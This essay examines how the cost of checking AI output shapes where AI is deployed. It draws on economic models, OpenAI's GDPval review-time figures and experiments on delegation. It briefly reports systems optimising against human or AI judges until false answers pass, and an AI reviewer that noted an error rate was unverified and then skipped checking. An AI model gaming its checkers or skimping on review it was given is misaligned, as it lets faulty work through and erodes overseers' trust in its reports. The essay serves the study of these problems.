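# Verification cost and where AI gets deployed

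## What it costs to check AI output, and why that might decide where AI is used

AI systems now write software, legal documents and medical notes, and whoever uses the result has to find out whether it is right. How hard that is depends on the work. A programmer who asks for a function that sorts a list of dates can run tests on it and see within seconds whether it passes. A lawyer who asks for a brief has to confirm that every case it cites exists and read enough of each one to see whether it supports the point. A doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis may wait years for the course of the illness to show whether it was right, and sometimes never finds out.

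Verification cost is everything people spend to find out whether an AI output is good enough to use. Some economists and AI researchers think this cost, more than the systems' capability, determines where people use AI. Capability here means how often a system produces an acceptable output on a task, regardless of who judges the output or how much judging it costs.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), a Project Syndicate essay carried by the magazine Social Europe, that wherever someone must answer for the outcome, AI output is a draft that somebody still has to check. The net gain is the time saved in drafting minus the time spent checking, which Frey calls a "verification tax". Earlier office software needed little of this checking. Spreadsheets could pass on bad inputs and search engines could return irrelevant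 pages, but they did not make up arithmetic or sources. A language model can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and telling them apart often takes the expertise that the AI supposedly replaces.

### What goes into the cost

The most visible part of verification cost is the reviewer's time. Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, explains in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) why this time is hard to budget. Unlike people who make something, who usually know when they have finished, checkers have no obvious point at which to stop, because they do not know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take. If they find one, they have to correct it and check again. If they find nothing, the effort feels wasted, and after enough such checks their attention slackens.

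The price of an hour of checking depends on who can do it. Almost anyone can run a software test, but only a qualified person can judge a scan or a tax opinion, and the number of such people is limited. The third part is the cost of tools such as test suites and citation databases, which are expensive to build and cheap to run. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms assemble AI services, allows that some checking is costly only because nobody has yet invested in the tools. It predicts that in those cases the cost of checking should hold back adoption (the share of people or firms doing a task who use AI for it) less as the tools improve. The fourth part is feedback delay, the time before it becomes clear whether an output was right. A firm that must wait a year to find out ties up money and carries the risk in the meantime.

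The loss from errors that get through isn't spent on checking, but it belongs in the account because anyone can reduce the other four parts by checking less. A figure for the cost of checking therefore means little without a detection rate, the share of faulty outputs that the check catches. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this tradeoff with a worker who chooses how deeply to check. Shallow checks catch the obvious errors. Deeper ones require the worker to redo the calculation, compare outside sources or call in an expert. One of the paper's example cost curves is *s* + *s*²/2, where *s* runs from 0 for no checking to 1 for the fullest check, so the last small step in depth costs twice as much as the first.

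Several people may also have to do the same check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes how the author of a scientific paper does the work of setting out an argument once, but every reader and reviewer who wants to know whether it holds has to reconstruct it. Similarly, a supervising partner, the other side's lawyers and a judge each have to check a legal brief.

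### Four ways to check

A mechanical check, such as a software test or a proof checker, is one that a machine runs at almost no cost per output. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good automatic checker: what it accepts is true, it costs far less than producing a candidate answer, and a system trained to get past it cannot do so with false answers. According to the paper, checkers that meet all three exist only for formal domains, namely proofs, program execution and the rules of games. Human raters and AI judges fail the third condition once a system optimises hard enough against them. Weak checkers also waste much of what AI can produce. In the paper's simulation, a checker whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality, choosing among 4,096 candidates, captured only about half the gain of a sound checker. Even in software, a function can pass every test and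 still fail on an input that nobody thought to try.

Sampling, or checking only some outputs, is a good way to estimate how often a system errs but a poor way to catch a particular error. If one output in a hundred is faulty, a reviewer who reads fifty at random has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Reviewers do better when they have some indication of where to look. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested this on six document-heavy tasks of the kind financial firms do daily, using four models in three set-ups. When the tool gave no indication of confidence, Ahuja's procedure required a person to review all of its output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence for each item, reviewers could start with the least confident items and stop after checking 49% of them. The remaining errors then stayed within a limit of 1% in 17 of 20 cases. The gap between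 100% and 49% somewhat overstates the benefit, because the tool was 96.2% accurate on average even without stating its confidence. At that accuracy, a reviewer who caught every fault could meet the same limit, on average, by reading about three quarters of the output at random.

Expert review is the usual check in law, medicine and much of finance. It takes a qualified person's time for each output, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of outputs.

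The last option is to use the output and wait for the outcome. This requires no checking beforehand, but it exposes the user to the full loss from any error, and the outcome may not reveal whether the output was right. A patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of a product built by a hundred workers that fails if any one of them makes a mistake. When it fails, the worker who made one connector still cannot tell whether the connector was at fault.

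### Two versions of the thesis, and the rival explanations

There are two versions of the claim that the cost of checking decides where AI is used. In the first, a firm doesn't use AI if telling good output from bad would cost too much. In the second, the firm uses AI anyway because the output is cheap and competitors are doing the same, and it either skips the check or makes only a token one. This is called unverified deployment, which means putting AI output to use without a check that can catch its likely errors.

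In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the first widely adopted AI systems clustered around chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check these in seconds. But as AI takes on longer and riskier tasks, they expect continued pressure to deploy it to push firms towards doing so without verification. Frey's essay contains the same tension. It argues mostly that the need for checking holds back AI use, but its leading example is a case where checking failed. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court with fabricated citations, which were caught by opposing counsel rather than the firm's own review.

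The two versions predict opposite things. Under the first, adoption should be low where checking is expensive, while under the second it can be high, with errors that surface late and in public. Someone who accepts both without saying when each applies can explain any pattern of adoption. Which version applies plausibly depends on who bears the loss. A firm has much more reason to hold back when it pays for its own errors than when it can leave them to clients or the public.

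Other factors could also explain where AI is used. Perhaps people use AI where it is good at the work and avoid it where it is bad, and checking hardly matters. Perhaps the law determines where AI is used, by requiring a licensed person to sign or by making someone liable for mistakes. AI may be missing from some workplaces only because the records it needs are in locked systems or on paper. Habit also plays some part, because people take years to change how they work, whatever the tool can do.

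These explanations overlap with the checking thesis, which makes them hard to test against it. Liability raises the loss from an undetected error, so a strict rule may look like a high cost of checking. Capability is the hardest to separate from checking, because developers can more easily train models on tasks that a machine can mark, so the checkable tasks tend to be the ones AI does well. A more informative test would be a task that AI does well but people find expensive to check. Ahuja's results show that capability still matters. Of 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, 57 produced a fully correct result in a single demonstration, but only 32 met a stricter standard for live use, which also covered repeatability, traceable sources and an informative confidence signal. Ahuja reads the gap as support for the checking thesis, but inaccuracy contributed to 22 of the 25 that fell short,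 and was the only cause in two.

### Older economics of things that are hard to check

Economists studied this problem long before AI. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the idea of credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. A shopper can inspect clothes before paying and can judge a wine by drinking it, but a car owner leaving a garage knows only that the car now runs. In such markets, according to Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, the expert may do too little, do more than the customer needs, or charge for work not done. In their model, competition keeps experts honest if a few conditions hold. One is that either the customer can verify what the expert did or a liability rule protects the customer from inadequate treatment.

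That condition may be harder to meet when the expert is a machine. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports experiments in which language models played both experts and customers. In one-off dealings between them, only liability solved the problem, not verifiability. Markets of human players worked much better than the AI markets when there was no protection or only verifiability. They worked worse under liability, partly because about a fifth of the human customers still stayed away.

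A second line of work concerns when a check is worth paying for. In Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), an investor backs a project whose return only the owner can see unless someone pays for an audit. The best contract resembles ordinary debt. The owner owes a fixed sum, and the investor audits only when the owner defaults, reporting a return too low to pay it. Insurers do much the same when they investigate only the losses for which someone files a claim. Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than a fixed rule, which was an early argument for sampling.

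The scheme saves money because the informed party calls for the audit in the bad cases and has a reason to do so. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is its stated confidence, which is a weak signal. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the confidence signals in Ahuja's tests scored between 0.63 and 0.65 on average at separating right answers from wrong ones. Townsend's auditors also never make mistakes, which can't be expected of a tired associate checking citations.

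### Is checking easier than doing?

There is little point in handing a task to AI if checking the answer takes as much work as producing it. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a short online post, Wentworth argues that checking is not always easier, though most people assume it is. Wentworth traces the assumption to P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science which implies that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. But NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture applies only where checking is already easy. Outside that class, checking can be harder than producing an answer. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

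Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the intuition comes from ordinary life. It is easier to review a paper than to write one, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. When it is unclear whether a program will ever stop, the person who ordered it can refuse it and ask for a plainer one. Wentworth answered that reviewers find their job easy only because nobody expects them to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one flaw meant death. Checking is hard when someone may have hidden a problem and the checker has to rule out every place it could be, as with secure software.

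Christiano granted that an attacker can concentrate on one spot while a defender has to cover them all. But he argued that under the same threat of death nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a fault. He added that a specific flaw is usually easy to confirm once it has been identified, and that AI can identify it. Another commenter pointed out that confirming reported bugs one by one never establishes that none remain.

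Christiano's argument is stronger for most commercial uses, because a buyer can set the terms. In another example from the thread, multiplying two large primes is easy, but telling from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is very hard. If the seller must also hand over the factors, the check becomes quick. Wentworth's objection still holds where the buyer does not know what to ask for. In a 2024 follow-up, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that most household goods are worse than they need to be in ways their owners never notice, and that work delegated to AI will disappoint in the same way. Some commenters replied that this changes the subject, because buying a fridge is still far less work than designing one, even if it may have faults its owner would never find.

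Experiments on language models suggest that whether checking is easier than producing an answer depends on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that puzzles such as Sudoku are much easier to check than to solve, while checking a recalled fact takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) qualifies the second finding. In its experiments with invented facts, models were reliably better at checking than at recalling, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models grade their own steps on very difficult mathematics, and each graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right. A model that approved every step would grade correctly exactly the share it had got right, so the result shows only that the models did better than that, not how many faulty steps they missed.

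Unlike a model working from memory, a person can look things up, but their time is limited. Catalini and colleagues point out that someone who can judge the work of one AI agent may be unable to judge the work of a hundred running at once. Suppose a lawyer needs a day to write a brief and a tenth of a day to check one. Checking ten AI-written briefs then fills the day, and an eleventh has to wait or go out unchecked.

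## When handing a task to AI pays: the arithmetic of one checked task

A person with a task to finish can do it by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and use whatever comes back. Let *H* be the cost of doing the task by hand, *a* the cost of running the AI and *v* the cost of checking its output. The output is right with probability *p*, which is the AI's capability on this task. The check has a detection rate of *d*, and an error that gets past it causes a loss of *L*. Assume that handwork is free of error and that anyone who catches an error redoes the whole task by hand. Delegating the task and checking the result then costs, on average,

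*a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*dH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*

The user pays for the AI and the check every time. With probability (1 − *p*)*d*, the output is wrong and the check catches it, so the user also pays *H* to redo the task. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), the output is wrong and the check misses it, which costs *L*. Without a check, the expected cost is *a* + (1 − *p*)*L*.

In this example, a task takes 400 minutes by hand and 100 minutes to check. The check catches 80% of faulty outputs, a missed error takes 2,000 minutes to fix, and running the AI costs almost nothing. The expected times in minutes are as follows.

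| Chance the AI is right | By hand | Delegated and checked | Delegated unchecked | Share of tasks with a missed error, under the cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 460 | 1,000 | none |
| 75% | 400 | 280 | 500 | 5% |
| 90% | 400 | 172 | 200 | 2% |
| 95% | 400 | 136 | 100 | 5% |
| 99% | 400 | 107 | 20 | 1% |

If the user checks every output, even a perfect model can cut the time by at most a factor of four, because the 100 minutes of checking remain. Saving more requires skipping the check. Checking lowers the expected total from 200 minutes to 172 when the model is right 90% of the time, but raises it from 100 to 136 at 95%. In general, checking saves time on average when *v* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *H*), the chance of catching an error times the time saved by catching it. In this example the two are equal when *p* is about 0.92.

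A better model can therefore make the finished work worse, because it becomes rational to stop checking. Just below the switching point, where people still check the work, 1.6% of tasks end with a missed error. Just above it, 7.8% do, because people no longer do the check that caught four errors in five. Unchecked work becomes as reliable as the checked work was only once the AI is right about 98.4% of the time.

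### How the price of a check changes the choice

When a check takes 100 minutes, delegating a task to AI and checking the result takes the least time if the AI is right between 58% and 92% of the time. When the check takes 300 minutes, delegating and checking is no longer the best choice for tasks the AI gets right 75% or 85% of the time. At 75%, doing the task by hand takes the least time, at 400 minutes, compared with 480 for delegating with a check and 500 without one. At 85%, delegating without a check takes the least time, at 300 minutes, compared with 408 with a check.

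The same increase in checking time therefore keeps AI out of one task and leads to its unchecked use in the other. As a rough rule, slow checking keeps AI out if the expected loss from unchecked errors is greater than the time the task takes by hand, and leads to unchecked use if the loss is smaller. Here the dividing line is 80%, where the expected loss equals the 400 minutes of handwork. Once the check takes more than 256 minutes, it is never the best option, however good or bad the AI is.

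The loss from a missed error also matters. If a missed error loses 20,000 minutes instead of 2,000, and the check still takes 100 minutes, doing the task by hand takes the least time on average until the AI is right 93% of the time. From there up to 99.4%, it is worth using the AI and checking its work. The choice therefore depends on several things besides checking time, and a large enough change in the AI's capability or in the loss from an error can outweigh it.

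The numbers also depend on generous assumptions about the checker. A better model may leave subtler errors, which a reviewer is less likely to notice. If the detection rate falls to 50%, a task at 90% capability averages 220 minutes with checking and 200 without, so checking no longer saves time. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a tenth of the correct outputs, redoing them adds 36 minutes at the same capability, which is also enough to make checking a waste. On the other hand, treating handwork as perfect understates the case for AI. If people get the task wrong 5% of the time and their errors lose as much time as the AI's, handwork averages 500 minutes, and AI becomes worth using at a lower capability.

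### OpenAI's figures for review time

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimate several of these quantities in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Its tasks, such as drawing up documents, slides and spreadsheets, come from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. On the 220 published tasks, a professional needs 404 minutes on average, and an expert grader took 109 minutes to assess the work. The professionals estimated their own times, and other experts reviewed those estimates, while software timed the graders.

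The paper then estimates how long a task takes if a professional tries the AI once, reviews the output, and does the task by hand if the output isn't good enough. The expected time is the model's time plus 109 minutes, plus 404 minutes multiplied by the chance that the output falls short. This is the formula above without the loss from missed errors, because it assumes a perfect check. A second estimate assumes the professional keeps asking for new attempts and reviewing them until one is acceptable. The four models are OpenAI's own, from 2024 and 2025.

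| Model | Output rated better than the professional's | Speedup, model time only | Speedup, one try then redo | Speedup, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 finished its drafts in about four and a half minutes, but with a single try, review and redoing left the professional with a time saving of only 11%. GPT-4o made the work slower, and more attempts made it slower still because each one needed another review. With either one try or several, AI saves time only if the share of acceptable outputs is larger than the combined model and review time divided by the time to do the task by hand. This threshold is about 28% for GPT-5. The o4-mini model is just above its own threshold and GPT-4o is far below it. Ahuja makes the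 same point about financial documents. Using AI to extract fixed fields is worthwhile even if a person reviews everything, because checking a field is much quicker than finding it, but using it for judgement-heavy work is not worthwhile when checking takes nearly as long as deciding.

Review time also limits the possible speedup. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates that a model as fast as GPT-5 could speed up this way of working by at most 3.6 times, even if every output were acceptable. OpenAI said when it announced the benchmark that frontier models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out review. The 3.6 limit reflects the same reasoning as Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this law to AI-assisted work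 more broadly, with the part that needs new human thinking as the limit.

The table probably understates what GPT-5 could save, because it counts an output as acceptable only if graders preferred it to the professional's. When other experts looked at a sample of GPT-5's losing outputs, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker, and they rated about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic. If professionals redid only that share and used the rest, the speedup from a single try would be about 2.2 times. Lijo notes that redoing a task from scratch is also a pessimistic assumption, since many drafts need only a repair. The real gain from repeated tries, however, is probably smaller than 1.39, because the calculation applies the average success rate to every task, while a professional who keeps retrying a task that the model cannot do spends 109 minutes on each failure.

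The estimate leaves out errors that reviewers miss, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Their experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs, or nearly 2% of all its outputs, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If reviewers missed one in five of these, a catastrophic error would get through about once in 270 tasks. If each such error caused more than 200 hours of extra work on average, that would cancel out the 44 minutes saved per task. The assumption that reviewers catch everything looks doubtful, because two graders agreed on which piece of work was better only 71% of the time.

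The 109 minutes may also be too high or too low an estimate for ordinary review. Graders compared work on a task they hadn't set, so a manager who knows the assignment might be faster. But a review that traces every figure to its source could take longer than ranking two reports. The paper also counts no review time for human work, although firms often review that too. If they spent the same 109 minutes on it, the ceiling would rise from 3.6 to about 4.5.

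Newer models produce acceptable outputs more often, but they don't by themselves shorten the review. With GPT-5's speed and a 90% acceptance rate, the same formula gives a speedup of 2.6 times. How close current models come to that acceptance rate depends on the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

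*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) includes a similar comparison in a model of the whole economy. Firms in the model use AI for a task when computing, review and correction together cost less than human labour. Esposito and Zhang assume that both methods deliver work of the same accepted quality, so the model excludes firms that skip the check.

### When the reviewer can choose how hard to look

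So far the check has been a fixed amount of work that the user either does or skips, but reviewers can also choose how thoroughly to check. Lijo models this choice with a result from search theory, which the US Navy developed in the 1940s. If an error is present, the chance of missing it falls exponentially with the time spent looking.

In Lijo's example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. Repairing the error takes 10 minutes, and missing it loses 600. Checking saves time on average only if the AI's error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best checking time increases with the error rate, from less than one minute at 1% to about 12 minutes at 10%.

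In both cases about 0.85% of the finished work is faulty, because the reviewer responds to the better model by spending less time checking. Quality improves only once the AI's error rate is so low that checking is no longer worth the time. Making errors easier to find, by contrast, lowers the break-even rate and with it the share of faulty work. Lijo finds that the faulty share stays constant with an exponential search curve but not with curves of other shapes. This is still more reassuring than the fivefold jump in the fixed-check example, because a reviewer who can adjust the amount of checking reduces it gradually instead of stopping all at once.

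The model also gives the time lost when a reviewer misjudges how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time but the reviewer believes it is wrong 1% of the time. The reviewer finishes about 12 minutes sooner, which looks like a productivity gain if only the time spent on the task is measured, but the share of faulty work rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. When the time lost to missed errors is included, each task takes 33.5 minutes longer than it would if the reviewer knew the true error rate. A reviewer who instead believes the AI is wrong ten times as often as it is loses only about seven minutes.

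Measuring the AI's error rate also takes a lot of checking. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%, someone must check 352 outputs of the same kind and find no errors. In the 400-minute example, skipping the check is worthwhile once the AI is right 92% of the time, so about 37 error-free outputs would be enough. Both figures hold only if the checks catch every error.

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs. Each brief had nine figures from company filings, and some contained one planted error. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600, so a full check saved time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs were faulty. The reviewer behaved more like the fixed-check model than like Lijo's own. When it had the true error rate, it looked up either nothing or all nine figures in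 96% of its reviews, and it switched between the two near the break-even point. Partial checks were still useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

In another part of the test, 30% of the drafts were faulty but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewing model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. No wrong figures survived when the instructions gave the true rate. Warning the model to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

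The opposite waste also occurred when the reviewer, with no information about the drafts' quality, checked every line of 20 error-free drafts. Drafting and reviewing together cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. These results come from one AI model that had the prices in its instructions, so they are weak evidence of how people behave.

### When someone else bears the loss

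The result changes if the person deciding whether to check bears only part of the loss from an error. Suppose the worker on the 400-minute task loses only 500 minutes from a missed error, a quarter of the full 2,000. Catching an error then saves the worker just 100 minutes, because they avoid losing 500 but spend 400 redoing the task. A check takes 100 minutes whether or not it finds an error, so the worker never checks. Delegating without checking takes them less time on average than doing the task by hand as long as the AI is right more than 20% of the time. If it is right 70% of the time, unchecked delegation takes an average of 150 minutes of the worker's time and 600 minutes of everyone's combined, compared with a combined 316 if the worker had checked.

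Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's *Delegation and Verification Under AI* builds a full model of this conflict. The worker chooses *x*, the probability of handing the task to the AI, and *s*, how deeply to check its work, from 0 to 1. (The paper writes *d* for *x*, but here *d* is the detection rate.) Workers differ in how efficiently they do the task by hand and how well they check. If they catch an error, they redo the task, but unlike in the simpler formula, they may get it wrong.

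In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so a success is worth 14 more than a failure. The institution gains 14 or loses 12, a difference of 26, and counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a cost. Doing the task by hand costs the least efficient worker 5 and the most efficient nothing. Checking costs *s*, the effort the worker puts into it. The chance of catching an error is 1 − 1/(1 + 2*ks*), where *k* is the worker's checking skill on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the most skilled worker at full effort catches only two-thirds of errors.

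Handing over the task without a check lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. The worker loses 1.4 as a result, so unchecked delegation is worthwhile for any worker whose effort by hand is greater than that. The institution loses 2.6 and can gain at most 1.5 from the worker's saved effort. With these numbers, unchecked delegation always harms the institution, yet it is the best choice for many workers. The paper calls this rational over-delegation because it requires no laziness or misjudgement, only a worker who bears less of the loss than the institution does. If their interests were the same, access to AI could not make the institution worse off in this model, since the worker could always keep working by hand.

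A worker whose cost of doing the task by hand is 2.5, the midpoint of the scale, checks nothing if their checking skill is below about 0.18. Between 0.18 and 0.37, they check, but too little to make up for the AI's weaker performance, so the institution is worse off than before. The institution gains only if their skill is above 0.37.

A slight improvement in checking skill can also change a worker's behaviour abruptly and make the finished work slightly worse. A more efficient worker, whose handwork costs 1, does everything by hand when their checking skill is just below 0.35. Just above 0.35, they delegate everything and check with about three-quarters of the maximum effort. They then catch roughly a third of the AI's errors, and the success rate falls from 75% to 74%.

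A better AI can have the same effect. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the worker's cost of delegating without checking falls from 1.4 to 0.7. A poor checker whose cost of doing the task by hand is 1 will then delegate it unchecked instead, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. This saves the worker effort, but the institution loses about 1.0 on each task. In the earlier example, by contrast, the switch away from checking lowered total costs.

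If the institution can observe checking, it can respond by paying for it directly. For the worker in the middle of the scale, a reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort lowers the skill at which checking starts from 0.18 to about 0.14. Training also helps. When gains in checking skill and in handwork efficiency cost the same, improving checking skill is usually the cheaper way for a worker to reach the institution's standard.

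The sudden jumps are less robust than the conflict of interest. They arise because the worker's payoff changes linearly with *x*, so it is best to delegate either everything or nothing. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows faster as the worker delegates more, some workers delegate only part of the time and the transition becomes gradual. Averaging over easy and hard tasks also blurs the boundaries. A firm with many workers and many kinds of task might therefore see no sudden change, even if the model describes each choice correctly.

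The paper illustrates how to fit the model to data, without claiming to test it, using 38 X-ray cases read by one clinician. The clinician alone matched the expert labels for all 14 conditions in 17 cases (44.7%), the AI alone in 14 (36.8%), and the clinician with the AI in 15 (39.5%). The estimate that the clinician catches 9.3% of the AI's errors therefore rests on the one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with the AI. The clinician also took longer with the AI than without it, and the paper subtracts an assumed amount of time for using the interface to estimate the verification cost. The calculation leaves out cases in which the clinician appeared to overrule a correct AI answer, although such mistakes are part of that cost.

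The model covers one worker with one task, so nobody waits for a reviewer. One extension limits the worker's time and attention. Some workers who would have preferred to do the task by hand then lack the time or attention for it, and those who are poor at checking give it to the AI without checking the result.

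## What models of the whole economy predict when checking is scarce

Models of a single worker or firm take the cost of a check as given. Across a whole economy, that cost can change because firms compete for the same qualified reviewers and because AI may take over the work that used to train new ones. Catalini and colleagues built a theoretical model of both effects. They estimate none of its quantities from data, and they take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given.

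### Two costs and four kinds of work

In the model, the cost of automating a task equals the task's difficulty divided by the product of computing power and knowledge. A task is difficult if doing it well depends on many things that are costly to measure. Knowledge includes public sources, such as scientific papers, and private ones, such as a firm's records. As computing power and knowledge grow, every task becomes cheaper to automate. Once automating a task costs less than the human wage, firms give it to AI agents, which are systems that carry out work with little supervision.

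Difficulty in this sense has little to do with education, because work that takes years of study can be easy to automate if its results are easy to measure. Wu (2026) contrasts this with the older view that education and prestige protect a job, in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a talk at a public meeting on AI and work in California.

The cost to verify a task, *C*, follows a different formula:

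*C* = *w*(*S*) × *t* / *S*

Here *t* is the feedback delay, *S* is the reviewer's experience, and *w*(*S*) is the wage a reviewer with that experience earns. Experience lowers the cost because someone who has seen many similar cases can judge how the work will turn out without waiting for the outcome. Suppose a reviewer with *S* = 10 earns $500 a day, and the firm's verification budget *B*, the most it will pay to check a task, is $1,000. The firm can afford to check any task whose outcome becomes clear within 20 days. With *S* = 5 and the same wage, the limit would be 10 days.

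The two costs divide all work into four zones.

| Zone | Cheap to automate | Affordable to check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | yes | yes | Finding a proof that a proof checker can test |
| Runaway risk | yes | no | Writing a program too large for anyone to audit line by line |
| Human artisan | no | yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | no | no | Choosing which new company to invest in |

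Suppose 70% of tasks are cheap to automate, 50% are affordable to check, and 40% are both. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the first two figures the measurability gap, which here is 20 percentage points. The runaway zone, which covers tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, is larger, at 30% of tasks. The gap is smaller because it subtracts the 10% of tasks that people can afford to check but agents cannot yet do cheaply. The two measures are equal when every task is cheap to automate. If people could still afford to check only half of all tasks, both would be 50%.

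A higher wage enlarges the runaway zone from both sides, since it makes agents more attractive and reviewers more expensive.

### Why scarce checking does not stop deployment

In this model, firms use agents in both the safe zone and the runaway zone. When checking is expensive, they still use AI for the task but leave the results unchecked. The firm saves on wages at once, while the losses may appear years later and fall partly on customers or the public. The firm's interests therefore conflict with society's, much as the worker's conflict with the institution's in Huang and colleagues' model.

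How much a firm spends on checking depends on how much of the loss it has to pay for. If it faces almost no liability, its verification budget falls to the minimum. It has more reason to check when it runs more agents, and less when the agents are better aligned with what people want. Checking also produces tools and knowledge about failures that help other firms, so each firm has a reason to leave the work to others.

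Catalini and colleagues call the resulting damage a "Trojan Horse" externality. They calculate it by multiplying the amount of agent work by the share that goes unchecked and by one minus alignment, which they measure on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example above, 30 of the 70 percentage points of automated work go unchecked, or about 43%. With 100 units of agent work and an alignment of 0.9, the damage is 4.3 units, which the economy can neither consume nor invest. Alignment declines as the measurability gap widens, unless people spend more time on steering and checking.

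Beyond a certain point, adding agents does more harm than good. Suppose one more unit of checked agent work adds one unit of output. If firms can check only 30% of agent work, more agents make the economy poorer whenever alignment is below about 0.57. If firms can check at least half, more agents never do net harm with these numbers.

The formal model fits poorly with the paper's view that quick checking explains which AI products spread first. If firms use AI wherever it is cheaper than labour, the cost of checking can explain only which products turned out well.

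*Redrawing the AI Map*, by contrast, predicts that organisations will keep control of evidence, review and sign-off where checking is expensive and responsibility is hard to pass on. They may still hand over separable parts of the work, such as extracting text from documents. The two theories differ mainly on whether a firm can escape responsibility for its errors, so each could be right in different industries.

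Catalini and colleagues cite Zillow Offers as one historical precursor. This home-buying business collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm had overvalued houses. Zillow held the houses on its own balance sheet, so the case is better evidence that errors can build up unseen than that firms pass the risk to others.

In the model, firms can check a larger share of work if stricter liability raises the budget *B*, better training raises experience *S*, or monitoring tools shorten the delay *t*. The paper also recommends cryptographic records of how an AI system produced its output. This is close to Catalini's own field, since MIT Sloan lists him as the founder of the MIT Cryptoeconomics Lab and a co-creator of the digital currency project Diem.

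### How much output the available reviewers can check

The economist Li Gan models a narrower problem. In Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, the share of output that gets checked is the smaller of 1 and

*m* + (1 − *m*)*V* / (*kG*)

*G* is the number of outputs, and *m* is the share of the checking that machines can do however many outputs there are. The rest takes *k* hours of human time per output, and *V* is review capacity, the total hours reviewers have available.

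In Gan's example, *m* is 0.2 and reviewers have time to check half of the work that machines can't. The checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If output doubles and review capacity stays the same, reviewers can check only a quarter of that work, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. If machines can do all the checking, *m* is 1 and the share stays at 1 at any level of output.

The number of outputs without a human check grows faster than their share of the total. Doubling output from 100 to 200 would triple that number from 50 to 150, because reviewers would still get to only 50. To keep the checked share at 0.6, the firm could double its review capacity, halve the time each check takes, or build tools that raise *m* from 0.2 to about 0.47.

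The equation is compatible with both versions of the checking thesis because it doesn't specify what the firm does with the 150 outputs that reviewers don't check. If the firm releases all 200 outputs, it has moved to unverified deployment. If it releases only what a person has checked, it can release 50 no matter how many drafts the AI produces, so a better model is worth little until review capacity grows.

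Gan also leaves out how often the unchecked outputs are wrong and which outputs reviewers choose to check. If reviewers start with the outputs the AI is least confident about, as in Ahuja's procedure, checking a smaller share does not necessarily let through proportionally more errors.

### Where future reviewers come from

In the long run, review capacity depends on training, which Catalini and colleagues argue AI will reduce. People learn to judge work by doing it. A junior who drafts contracts beside an experienced lawyer learns which details matter and what tends to go wrong. If AI does the drafting, the junior misses that practice, and later fewer people can check the AI's work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

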